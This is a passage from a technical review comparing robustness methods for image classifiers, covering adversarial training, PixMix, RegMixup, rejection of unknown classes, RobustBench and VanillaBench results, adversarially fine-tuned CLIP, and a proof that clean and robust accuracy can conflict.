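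$$L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \eta\, L(\theta, \bar{x}, \bar{y}),$$

usually with $\eta = 1$. Mixup works best when most blends are close to one of the two originals. With the extra term, the best results came from blends near half and half. The network learns to be confident about plain images and to divide its confidence on heavy blends, which look somewhat like unfamiliar images.

### What each method gained and lost

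The table gives the detection accuracy rate (DAR), which counts correct labels and justified rejections, in percent for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Novel-class | Unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.20 | 80.92 | 3.57 | 74.61 | 62.62 |
| Noise | 89.24 | 84.94 | 29.60 | 51.93 | 56.28 |
| Adversarial | 85.50 | 80.26 | 68.55 | 49.76 | 13.31 |
| PixMix | 92.91 | 85.36 | 5.59 | 87.98 | 99.73 |
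| RegMixup | 93.26 | 82.16 | 14.77 | 69.41 | 89.99 |

Adversarial training raised the score on attacked images by 65 points over the baseline and lowered the score on unrecognisable images by 49 points. PixMix did best on corrupted images and on both kinds of unknown class, but hardly helped against attacks. No method came first on more than three of the five kinds of test data.

Some of the adversarial scores depend heavily on rejection. The RegMixup networks labelled 0.00% of the attacked images correctly under both the $\ell_\infty$ and the $\ell_2$ attack, so their adversarial score of 14.77% comes entirely from rejecting images. An attack aimed at the rejection threshold might remove most of this score. The adversarially trained networks depend less on rejection, with a robust accuracy of 48.8% under $\ell_\infty$ and 59.4% under $\ell_2$.

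Hendrycks and colleagues reported that PixMix improved every safety measure they tried, including resistance to attacks. But they limited attacks on their CIFAR networks to 2/255, and PixMix still had an error rate of 82.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.3% for the baseline. At the usual limit of 8/255, Spratling measured a robust accuracy of 0.00% for PixMix. Spratling's experiment confirmed the gain on corrupted images, with accuracy rising from 74.6% to 88.3%.

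RegMixup also had mixed results. Pinto and colleagues reported better accuracy on clean and corrupted images and better rejection of unknown classes. Spratling's networks were also more accurate on clean and corrupted images, but their AUROC was slightly below the baseline's when the unknown images were house numbers (94.3% against 96.0%) or CIFAR-100 objects. Spratling's experiment was not an exact replication, because it used a smaller network and new code for the method.

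PixMix's near-perfect score on unrecognisable images is probably weak evidence of how well it helps a network detect unfamiliar objects. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained another network to recognise types of scene, PixMix raised its AUROC from between 42% and 72% to 100% on two kinds of random noise and on blobs. On photographs of new types of scene, it rose only from 61.5% to 62.3%. In Spratling's CIFAR-100 networks, PixMix similarly raised the AUROC on shuffled pixels from 70.8% to 99.5% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 objects from 76.2% to 74.1%.

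The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had an average AUROC of about 73% over the four sets of unrecognisable images, well above chance, but they rejected only 13% of these images at the fixed threshold. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 27% for shuffled pixels and 16% for random noise, so the networks were usually more confident about these images than about real test photographs.

The other CIFAR-100 results mostly follow the same pattern. Adversarial training scored 48.94% on attacked images and 4.31% on unrecognisable ones, while PixMix scored 11.28% and 95.67%. The exception was RegMixup, which scored 28.98% on unrecognisable images, far below the baseline's 49.76%. A method that rejects noise well on one data set therefore may not do so on another, even with the same architecture.

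The comparison is not perfectly even. Spratling based the training settings on published advice for adversarial training, so the other methods might do better with settings chosen for them. PixMix also uses almost 19,000 extra images, and adversarial training needs many times more computation.

### Different summaries, different winners

The ranking of the five methods depends on how one combines the scores. In the next table, the first column of numbers comes from Spratling, and the other two are new calculations from the published CIFAR-10 scores.

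| Training | Mean of all five kinds | Mean without unrecognisable images | Lowest single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.98 | 63.08 | 3.57 |
| Noise | 62.40 | 63.93 | **29.60** |
| Adversarial | 59.48 | **71.02** | 13.31 |
| PixMix | **74.31** | 67.96 | 5.59 |
| RegMixup | 69.92 | 64.90 | 14.77 |

PixMix has the highest overall mean and adversarial training has the lowest. When unrecognisable images are excluded, adversarial training ranks first. Noise training has the highest minimum score, which is the relevant figure when an attacker chooses the input, although its overall mean is lower than the baseline's.

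Some of these reversals are less robust than others. Adversarial training leads PixMix only if unrecognisable images make up less than about 3.4% of the total weight, with the other four kinds sharing the rest equally. On CIFAR-100, PixMix stays first even when unrecognisable images are excluded, at 56.8% against 54.3% for adversarial training.

Noise training has the highest minimum on both data sets, but that result depends on grouping the two attacks together. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 38.0% under the $\ell_2$ attack and 4.1% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. If the benchmark counted the attacks as separate kinds of data, the minimum for noise training would probably be much lower.

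### Other rejection scores and thresholds

Spratling rescored the same networks with the largest logit, the energy score and GEN, another score that uses the softmax outputs. PixMix had the highest overall mean every time. On CIFAR-10, its mean stayed between 73.5% and 74.3%, and adversarial training stayed last. RegMixup was second with the softmax and logit scores, and the baseline was second with the energy score and GEN. With the energy score, RegMixup's result on attacked images fell from 14.77% to 3.27%, which confirms how fragile those rejections were.

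Loosening the threshold to accept 99% of the correctly labelled clean images had a larger effect. The baseline's mean on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.98% to 48.06%, because it rejected far fewer images of unknown classes. This was the lowest mean, just below adversarial training's 48.10%. PixMix's mean fell by only about 3 points. When unrecognisable images were excluded, adversarial training no longer had the highest mean, with 59.6% against 64.7% for PixMix.

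PixMix ranks first on both data sets under every tested setting of the rejection score and threshold. Spratling concludes more broadly that the benchmark's results do not seem to depend on either, which is too strong for the rest of the ranking.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured how strongly rejection scores and training methods interact across their 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s. The type of unknown class accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between training method and rejection score accounted for another 21%, far more than either did alone.

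Several of the leading scores performed best, or nearly so, on the network trained with the original 2015 recipe, the same network researchers usually use to develop and test new scores. Two of them, ReAct and SCALE, rely on patterns of unusually large features, and newer training methods change those patterns. The performance of scores based on distances or on summary statistics of the features varied less from network to network.

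Krumpl and colleagues also examined the common belief that more accurate classifiers are better at rejecting unknown classes. Among networks with clean accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe, average AUROC rose with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Most of these networks were adversarially trained, so the rise largely reflects the damage that adversarial training does to both accuracy and rejection, as in Spratling's experiment. Above 76.2%, average AUROC declined with accuracy, but so weakly (−0.08) that it is safer to say that further gains in accuracy did not improve rejection.

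In their results, the softmax score separated known images from unknown ones with an AUROC of 90.7% when the known images were correctly labelled, but only 67.7% when they were mislabelled. The low scores on mislabelled images reduce its AUROC but not its DAR, which helps to explain why it can look better under DAR.

### Training against attacks of different strengths

Adversarial training limits the size of the changes made to training images, and this limit can be varied. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet18 at each of five limits and tested every network at all five, using 20 steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

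| Limit in training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard model) | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

In almost every column, the network trained at the same limit as the test does best. Clean accuracy falls steadily as the training limit rises. Training at 1/255 lowers it by 2 points but raises accuracy under the weakest attack by 29 points, whereas moving from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers it by more than 4 points and raises accuracy under the strongest attack by less than 7. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes and slightly larger images, training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

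The claim that "adversarial training lowers clean accuracy" is therefore incomplete without the perturbation limit used in training. Spratling used 8/255, the limit that lowers clean accuracy most in this table. A smaller limit might also have reduced the rejection of unknown classes less, but Hou and Liu did not test rejection.

They also trained a single network to cover all five limits. It takes the expected attack strength as an extra input, and a small added module uses it to rescale and shift the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10 it reached 93.85% without an attack and 45.16% at 8/255, and it beat the best of the five separate networks at every strength except zero. It was less successful on Tiny-ImageNet. With a larger architecture, it scored 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for the network trained at that limit.

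The high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy come from different settings of the extra input, so the result does not show that one classifier can have both. An operator who doesn't know whether an image has been attacked has to choose one setting. Hou and Liu report that the network still performs well when the setting and the attack do not match, but the scores above apply only when they match.

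### Robust and non-robust features in medical images

Adversarial training may lower clean accuracy because it stops a network from using non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but that tiny changes to the input can reverse. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) measured how useful these features are in five collections of small medical images, including tissue slides, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They trained one architecture in three ways.

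The first network was trained on ordinary images and could use every feature. The second was trained adversarially using TRADES, with perturbations limited to 4/255, so it relied mainly on robust features.

Mouton and colleagues trained the third network on non-robust features alone. They took the training images that the first network labelled correctly and picked a new class for each at random. They changed the pixels by at most 4/255 so that the first network gave the new class, then relabelled the image to match. To a specialist, these images would look unaltered but mislabelled. Only the tiny changes reliably linked the images to their new labels. They then tested the third network on the original test images with their original labels.

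The network reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. These accuracies are averaged over classes so that a common class does not dominate them. Non-robust features therefore carry information about the class.

Of the other two networks, the standard model scored higher on clean tissue slides (88.6% against 76.1%), and the adversarially trained one scored higher on corrupted slides (45.8% against 24.9%). The pattern was the same for retinal scans, where the standard model scored 82.9% on clean images and 27.7% on corrupted ones, and the adversarially trained model scored 72.6% and 60.9%. The adversarially trained network did better on corrupted images in four of the five collections, all except chest X-rays. Under AutoAttack, the standard models scored at most 0.04%, and the adversarially trained ones scored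 between 57% and 74%.

The gains on corrupted images are far larger than in Spratling's experiment, where adversarial training left accuracy on corrupted images about the same as the baseline. The size of the effect evidently depends on the images. It may also depend on the comparison, because Mouton and colleagues did not train any network with noise or other alterations meant to prepare it for corrupted images, and they acknowledge that doing so could shrink the gap. On CIFAR-10, PixMix improved accuracy on corrupted images far more than adversarial training did, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A hospital worried about blurred scans should therefore try such methods before accepting a 10-point loss on clear ones. The images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, and all the corruptions were artificial.

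### Adversarially fine-tuned vision-language models

CLIP, which was trained on web images and their captions, can classify images without being trained on a particular list of classes. It compares the image with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Training CLIP from scratch is expensive, so researchers usually continue training the finished model on adversarial examples. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary CLIP with three such versions, TeCoA, TGA and FARE, all trained further on ImageNet with perturbations limited to 4/255. The table gives average accuracy over 16 data sets in percent, and its last row is the alternative the paper proposes.

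| Model | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| TGA | 56.3 | 50.2 | 49.6 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0 | 57.2 | 53.5 |

The three versions lost between 13 and 20 points of clean accuracy. To find out where the robustness came from, Nie and colleagues copied FARE's layers into ordinary CLIP one at a time, starting from the input. On images of everyday objects, replacing the first layer alone raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%, and replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%. Replacing deeper layers added little, and on photographs of flowers, which were not part of the extra training, it gradually lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

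R-Adapt+ doesn't change any of CLIP's weights. It smooths the image slightly before the first layer and mixes the output of the first attention module with a fixed pattern learned from 2,000 adversarial images. The smoothing removes fine detail, which contains much of an attacker's change, and the fixed pattern makes the module less sensitive to the rest of that change.

The accuracies measured under attack may be too high. TeCoA loses only 1.4 points between clean images and AutoAttack at 4/255, while the ResNet18 that Hou and Liu trained at that limit lost 23 points under PGD. Plain PGD lowered the accuracy of R-Adapt+ more than AutoAttack did, although AutoAttack should be the stronger test, so the robust accuracy of R-Adapt+ is at most 53.5%. Using the lowest figure for each model reduces the lead of R-Adapt+ over FARE from 4.4 points to 0.7, and an attack designed for the smoothing and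 the fixed pattern might put FARE ahead.

The clean results, which do not depend on the strength of any attack, suggest that part of the lost accuracy comes from how the extra training was done. Continued training on ImageNet can make a general model worse at recognising flowers or scenes, whether or not the training images are adversarial. A version of CLIP trained further on clean ImageNet images for the same time would help separate that loss from the accuracy lost by making the model robust.

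### From small networks to large ones

Small networks take little compute to retrain, so the experiments can be repeated, and they can establish that a training method causes a gain on one kind of data and a loss on another. One such case is enough to refute the idea that robustness to attacks brings robustness in general. The size of the gain or loss is much less likely to be the same in other networks.

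Hou and Liu repeated their experiment on WideResNet-28-10, which has about three times as many weights as ResNet18. The clean accuracy lost by training at 8/255 instead of on clean images changed only a little with the larger network. It fell from 11.0 to 9.0 points on CIFAR-10 and from 19.8 to 18.1 on CIFAR-100, but rose from 8.9 to 10.0 on Tiny-ImageNet.

When Hendrycks and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks on full-size photographs from ImageNet, adversarial training at 8/255 also raised clean error, from 23.9% to 45.5%, and lowered the average AUROC for unknown classes from 79.7% to 69.8%. It raised the mean corruption error from 78.2% to 92.6%, the opposite of its effect on most of the medical images. The harm to clean accuracy and rejection is therefore more consistent than the effect on corrupted images, which varies with the data.

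None of these experiments covers training from scratch on vast collections of web images, which is the main way today's largest models differ from a ResNet18. Such a collection may already contain abstract patterns and many of the supposedly unknown objects, so a method that helps a small network reject them might not help a large one. The CLIP study starts from a model trained this way but changes only the last stage of training. To find out whether the methods help large models, researchers would have to train one from scratch with each method, preferably several times, which would cost far more than most research groups can afford.

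## Comparisons of published models

Researchers who cannot afford to train large networks can download trained ones and run the same tests on each. RobustBench supplies the weights of many of the models it ranks, and Croce and colleagues used its collection to study how robustness relates to properties such as fairness, privacy leakage and calibration. Such comparisons cover more models, and much larger ones, than retraining experiments do.

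Comparisons of published models are less useful for identifying what causes differences in performance, because the models usually differ in more than their training method. The results also depend on which models are compared. Developers seeking a high ranking tune their models for whatever the ranking measures, and the top-ranked models may have weaknesses that nobody checked for.

### RobustBench leaders on all five kinds of data

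In November 2024, Spratling took 16 models from the top of the RobustBench rankings, including the highest-ranked model with available weights in each ranking. The table gives the detection accuracy rate (DAR), in percent, for 12 of them.

| Data set | Network | Trained to resist | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Novel-class | Unrecognisable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-18-2 | Corruption | 94.16 | 86.63 | 40.76 | 71.32 | 68.59 | 72.29 |
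| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | Corruption | 93.31 | 89.69 | 19.73 | 56.40 | 54.56 | 62.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | $\ell_2$ attacks | 93.53 | 88.70 | 82.80 | 73.49 | 48.53 | 77.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 92.04 | 86.72 | 86.36 | 59.26 | 21.21 | 69.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 92.06 | 86.71 | 86.43 | 60.10 | 22.42 | 69.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | Corruption | 81.99 | 78.02 | 12.41 | 52.05 | 72.63 | 59.42 |
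| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 80.38 | 72.74 | 63.99 | 42.86 | 5.94 | 53.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-L12 | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 75.95 | 72.25 | 58.85 | 34.18 | 60.11 | 60.27 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-Base | Corruption | 85.75 | 74.69 | 32.10 | 46.50 | 99.61 | 67.73 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | Corruption | 80.90 | 74.77 | 15.75 | 37.83 | 58.85 | 53.62 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 80.40 | 78.86 | 76.90 | 45.60 | 95.71 | 75.49 |
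| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 79.80 | 79.26 | 76.10 | 46.70 | 98.98 | 76.17 |

The highest mean on any data set was 77.41%, and the network that achieved it rejected fewer than half of the unrecognisable images. The two CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks did best on adversarial examples but rejected only 21 to 22% of unrecognisable images. The top CIFAR-100 network for the same attack rejected 5.94%.

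On ImageNet, the leading adversarially trained models rejected almost all unrecognisable images, so adversarial training does not always prevent a network from rejecting noise. The models' worst scores, around 46%, were on novel classes. The test images may partly explain these scores, because one of the three novel-class sets is Textures, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet classes in a quarter of the Textures images they checked.

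Spratling suggests that architecture may help, because XCiT-L12 is a transformer and rejected far more unrecognisable images than the other adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks. This is hard to judge from the ImageNet results, where ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, rejected 98.98% of such images and ResNet50 rejected only 58.85%. A network therefore doesn't have to be a transformer to do well, and training on ImageNet isn't enough. Newer architectures, larger networks and different training recipes could all explain the differences.

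Spratling also found it remarkable that the leaders improved so little on the simple ResNet18s of the retraining experiment. On CIFAR-100, none matched the 64.60% mean of the network trained with PixMix. Spratling concluded that much of the effort on adversarial robustness may have been wasted.

RaWideResNet-70-16 is more fairly compared with the adversarially trained ResNet18, which it beat on all five kinds of CIFAR-10 data. The adversarial score rose from 68.55% to 86.43%, the clean score from 85.50% to 92.06% and the mean by 10 points. The CIFAR-100 WideResNet-70-16 also beat its ResNet18 counterpart on all five. Some of this progress comes from using much larger networks.

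When unrecognisable images are excluded, RaWideResNet-70-16 averages 81.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.0% for PixMix. With the same exclusion, XCiT-L12 loses first place among the published CIFAR-100 models, averaging 60.3% against 65.0% for WideResNet-70-16.

### How much harm accepted noise does

Spratling argues that the leading adversarially trained models are insecure because an attacker can fool them with random images that take almost no effort to make. Whether this matters depends on what the attacker gains from a wrong label.

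In many uses, accepting noise does little harm, and a low score on unrecognisable images doesn't undermine a defence against small changes to real ones. An adversarial example can make a car misread a real road sign, whereas random pixels sent to a photo-sorting program only result in a meaningless picture labelled "frog". Anyone who wanted that label could get it by uploading a photograph of a frog. The benchmark's random images also don't target a particular label.

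Some systems need to reject noise. A face-recognition door lock should not open for a screen of static. A faulty camera can also produce noise without an attacker, and a monitoring system that confidently labels the noise may hide the fault.

Spratling proposes using one model to reject unknown classes and an adversarially robust one to label the remaining images. The PixMix networks rejected over 95% of unrecognisable images, so the first model could probably reject simple noise. However, attackers could also target the first model, either by altering a road sign until the model rejected it or by altering noise until the model accepted it. Spratling accepts that such combinations would need the same full set of tests.

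The novel-class scores are more worrying for ordinary use because unfamiliar objects appear even when no one is trying to fool the classifier. XCiT-L12 wrongly accepted 66% of the novel-class images, and the two ImageNet leaders accepted more than half.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on new defences usually report the defended model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy of a comparable standard model. *VanillaBench* adds this comparison for all 186 models in RobustBench's four adversarial rankings. It defines the gap as the robust model's clean accuracy minus a reference accuracy, so a gap of −10 means the robust model is 10 points less accurate on clean data.

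Three of the references come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. They are the best standard model on each data set, the median model and the median of the ten best. Another reference is a standard model with the same architecture, or a related one if none was available. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points.

| Ranking | Robust models | Best standard model | Median of top ten | Median standard model | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
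|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | −12.0 | −11.8 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | −7.7 | −7.5 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | −29.5 | −27.2 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | −17.9 | −16.7 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

*VanillaBench* also compares each robust model with the best standard model published by the same year. This hardly changes the result, because standard models had reached their record accuracy by 2020 on the CIFAR data sets and by 2022 on ImageNet.

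The right reference depends on the decision. A company choosing between a robust model and the best standard one needs the gap between them. But that gap includes the benefit of larger networks and more training data, so it overstates how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy. Comparing models with the same architecture gives a better estimate of that effect. The median is harder to interpret because it depends on which models people submitted. ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and using the median instead of the best model as the reference almost halves the gap.

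The architecture comparison is inexact for 94 of its 184 robust models, which are matched only with a related architecture. For example, *VanillaBench* compares WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8.

The CIFAR-100 comparison also seems to contain a mistake. Its most robust model, a WideResNet-70-16, has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of 20.21 points. The reference accuracy must therefore be 95.34%, which is the figure used for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap less than 6 points. The mean gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is a safer estimate, although it is based on only ten models.

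Even when a robust model and a standard model have exactly the same architecture, their training may differ in ways other than adversarial training. For ImageNet, the benchmark's accuracies for standard models come from the original training recipes, although better recipes exist for some of the networks. About a quarter of the robust models in the two CIFAR $\ell_\infty$ rankings used extra training data. Both differences tend to make adversarial training appear to reduce clean accuracy less than it does. This may be one reason why Hou and Liu measured larger reductions on both CIFAR data sets when they retrained ResNet18.

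*VanillaBench* repeats its Papers with Code comparison without the models labelled as using extra training data, but the website's labels appear unreliable. CoCa has the best ImageNet accuracy, 91.0%, in both versions, even though it was pretrained on a vast collection of captioned web images.

The gap has narrowed. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the best standard accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%. As of July 2026, the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024, so its rankings cannot show whether the gap has narrowed further.

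### Robustness to attacks and to natural changes

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, controlled for architecture more carefully by including several versions of the same one. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet models. They collected some from public sources and trained others themselves, including the Swin-L that Spratling tested. For their own adversarial training, they used an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255.

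The models were tested on ten image collections. Three are close to the standard test set, and the other seven contain changes such as new viewpoints, artistic styles and artificial corruption. The table compares standard and adversarially trained versions of the models on some of these collections. The figures are accuracies in percent, except in the corruption column, which gives 100 minus the mean corruption error so that higher is better in every column.

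| Architecture | Training | Clean | New viewpoints and backgrounds | Difficult photographs | Art and cartoons | Sketches | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | Standard | 78.2 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 40.5 | 27.9 | 30.7 |
| ResNet152 | Adversarial | 72.4 | 13.0 | 5.4 | 47.2 | 29.9 | 24.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Standard | 84.3 | 27.1 | 41.3 | 53.5 | 40.1 | 55.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | 78.1 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 59.4 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
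| Swin-B | Standard | 83.4 | 25.5 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 32.4 | 45.6 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.8 | 15.5 | 13.1 | 53.5 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| ViT-B | Standard | 75.8 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 32.8 | 23.7 | 34.3 |
| ViT-B | Adversarial | 73.4 | 12.7 | 8.9 | 50.7 | 35.7 | 36.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that there is an inherent trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within an architecture. The table shows, more specifically, that all four adversarially trained networks did worse on new viewpoints and difficult photographs but better on art and sketches. Liu and colleagues think adversarial training makes networks rely less on texture and more on shape, which drawings preserve.

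An average over these collections therefore depends on how many of them change image style. Liu and colleagues' average also includes the three collections close to the standard test set, so part of its drop comes from lower clean accuracy.

ViT-B is an exception to their conclusion. Its average rose from 35.8% to 39.1% after adversarial training. They suggest that the adversarial examples added useful variety to its training data. But the standard ViT-B was a weak baseline, since a version first trained on a larger dataset averaged 51.9%.

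*EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for training robust models, describes methods such as AdvProp that use adversarial examples to improve accuracy on both clean and shifted images. This is further reason to doubt that the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is inherent, although higher accuracy on shifted images does not prove that a network resists strong attacks.

Clean and robust accuracy can be positively or negatively correlated, depending on which models are compared. The next table gives results, in percent, for four of the adversarially trained networks on 1,000 images.

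| Architecture | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 67.0 | 34.1 |
| ResNet152 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 |

In this group, the more accurate networks are also more robust. Yet on the full test set, the adversarially trained ResNet50 was about 10 points less accurate than the standard ResNet50. A better architecture can raise both clean and robust accuracy, even though adversarial training lowers each architecture's clean accuracy.

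An earlier comparison of 18 ImageNet models, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), found that designers had sacrificed robustness when they pursued accuracy alone. This finding is consistent with the positive relation among adversarially trained networks. Neither result shows what would happen to a single network if its training changed.

Small differences in training can also make one defence look better than another. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained the same Swin-S network with and without two common data augmentation methods, Mixup and RandAugment. Together, these raised clean accuracy from 73.9% to 76.4% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.7% to 54.9%. A new defence could therefore beat an older one by several points just because its developers used a more modern training recipe.

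The limit on the size of changes used in training also affects robustness on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, a ResNet152 trained with changes of up to 16/255 scored 41.0%, while one trained with changes of up to 4/255 scored 46.7%. At 8/255, the model trained at 16/255 scored higher.

### Clean accuracy and the rejection of unknown classes

According to Krumpl and colleagues, Vaze and colleagues reported in 2022 a significant correlation between a classifier's clean accuracy and its ability to reject unknown classes, and Galil and colleagues found the same across many pretrained networks using the softmax score. Both studies compared different architectures and tested only a few rejection scores.

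Part of such a correlation is arithmetic, because the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROC for known images that the classifier labels correctly and the AUROC for those it mislabels:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $a$ is clean accuracy. If the two values for the softmax score stay at the 90.7% and 67.7% that Krumpl and colleagues measured, raising accuracy by 10 points adds 2.3 points to the AUROC, even though the network has become no better at recognising unfamiliar objects. For GRAM, a score based on statistics from several layers of the network, both values were 89.7%, so higher accuracy brings no automatic gain.

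This cannot be the full explanation, because the rise and slight decline that Krumpl and colleagues found among their 56 ResNet-50s also appeared when they counted only correctly labelled known images.

Across all 56 networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.04. Krumpl and colleagues report even this as highly significant, but a correlation that weak among 56 networks could easily arise by chance. Their test presumably counted thousands of combinations of network, rejection score and test set as separate observations. Results from the same network are not independent, so the significance of the slight decline is also doubtful.

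The average does not show how much results differed between detection scores. As accuracy rose above that of the original recipe, detection performance fell markedly for SCALE and ReAct, barely for GEN and GRAM, and not at all for KLM. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the fall to training methods such as Mixup and CutMix, which compress the network's features and narrow the range of its largest logits, so known and unknown images overlap more.

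The older and newer findings are compatible if the effect of extra accuracy on rejection depends on where that accuracy comes from. A better architecture may improve both labelling and rejection, while a training recipe that adds the last few points of accuracy may not help rejection. The main experiment by Krumpl and colleagues used only one architecture, so it cannot test whether a better one improves both, although a smaller check on vision transformers supported their main findings.

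Spratling's results also give little reason to rely on clean accuracy when choosing a model to reject inputs. The five CIFAR-10 networks in the table differ by only about 2 points on clean data but by 17 on novel classes. On ImageNet, DeiT-Base scores 6 points higher than ConvNeXt-L on clean data, but their novel-class scores are almost identical.

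## Mathematical arguments about clean and robust accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually label clean images less accurately than standard networks do. Experiments can't show that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a better training method might remove it. Mathematical proofs can settle the question, but only for data that meet their assumptions. Researchers have proved that the loss is unavoidable on some kinds of data and that an accurate and robust classifier exists for others, but it is less clear which kind real images are.

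### A task where no classifier can have both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task with two equally likely classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

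When $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the strong feature gives the right class 95% of the time. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class by shifting each one by that amount. Their average then predicts the correct class only 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

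Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is $0.95 \times 0.01/0.05$, or 19%. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

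The proof depends on the inputs for which the strong and weak features indicate different classes. These make up 5% of clean inputs, where the weak features are right, and 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can predict against the class the weak features indicate in at most a fifth of the clean disagreements. It can't distinguish these from disagreements created by an attacker, so the same limit applies under attack, and its accuracy there is at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$.

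A classifier could also make some of its errors on inputs where the features agree, but this would raise its robust accuracy less. Let $e_a$ and $e_d$ be the rates at which it goes against the weak features when they agree and disagree with the strong one. Its clean error is $p\,e_a + (1-p)\,e_d$, and its robust accuracy is at most $(1-p)\,e_a + p\,e_d$. For $p \ge 0.5$, its robust accuracy is therefore at most $p/(1-p)$ times its clean error.

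The theorem requires $p$ to be at least 0.5 and below 1, and the attacker must be able to change each feature by at least $2\eta$. If the attacker could change each feature by at most 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack. When the conditions hold, the bound applies to every classifier, regardless of how much training data it had.

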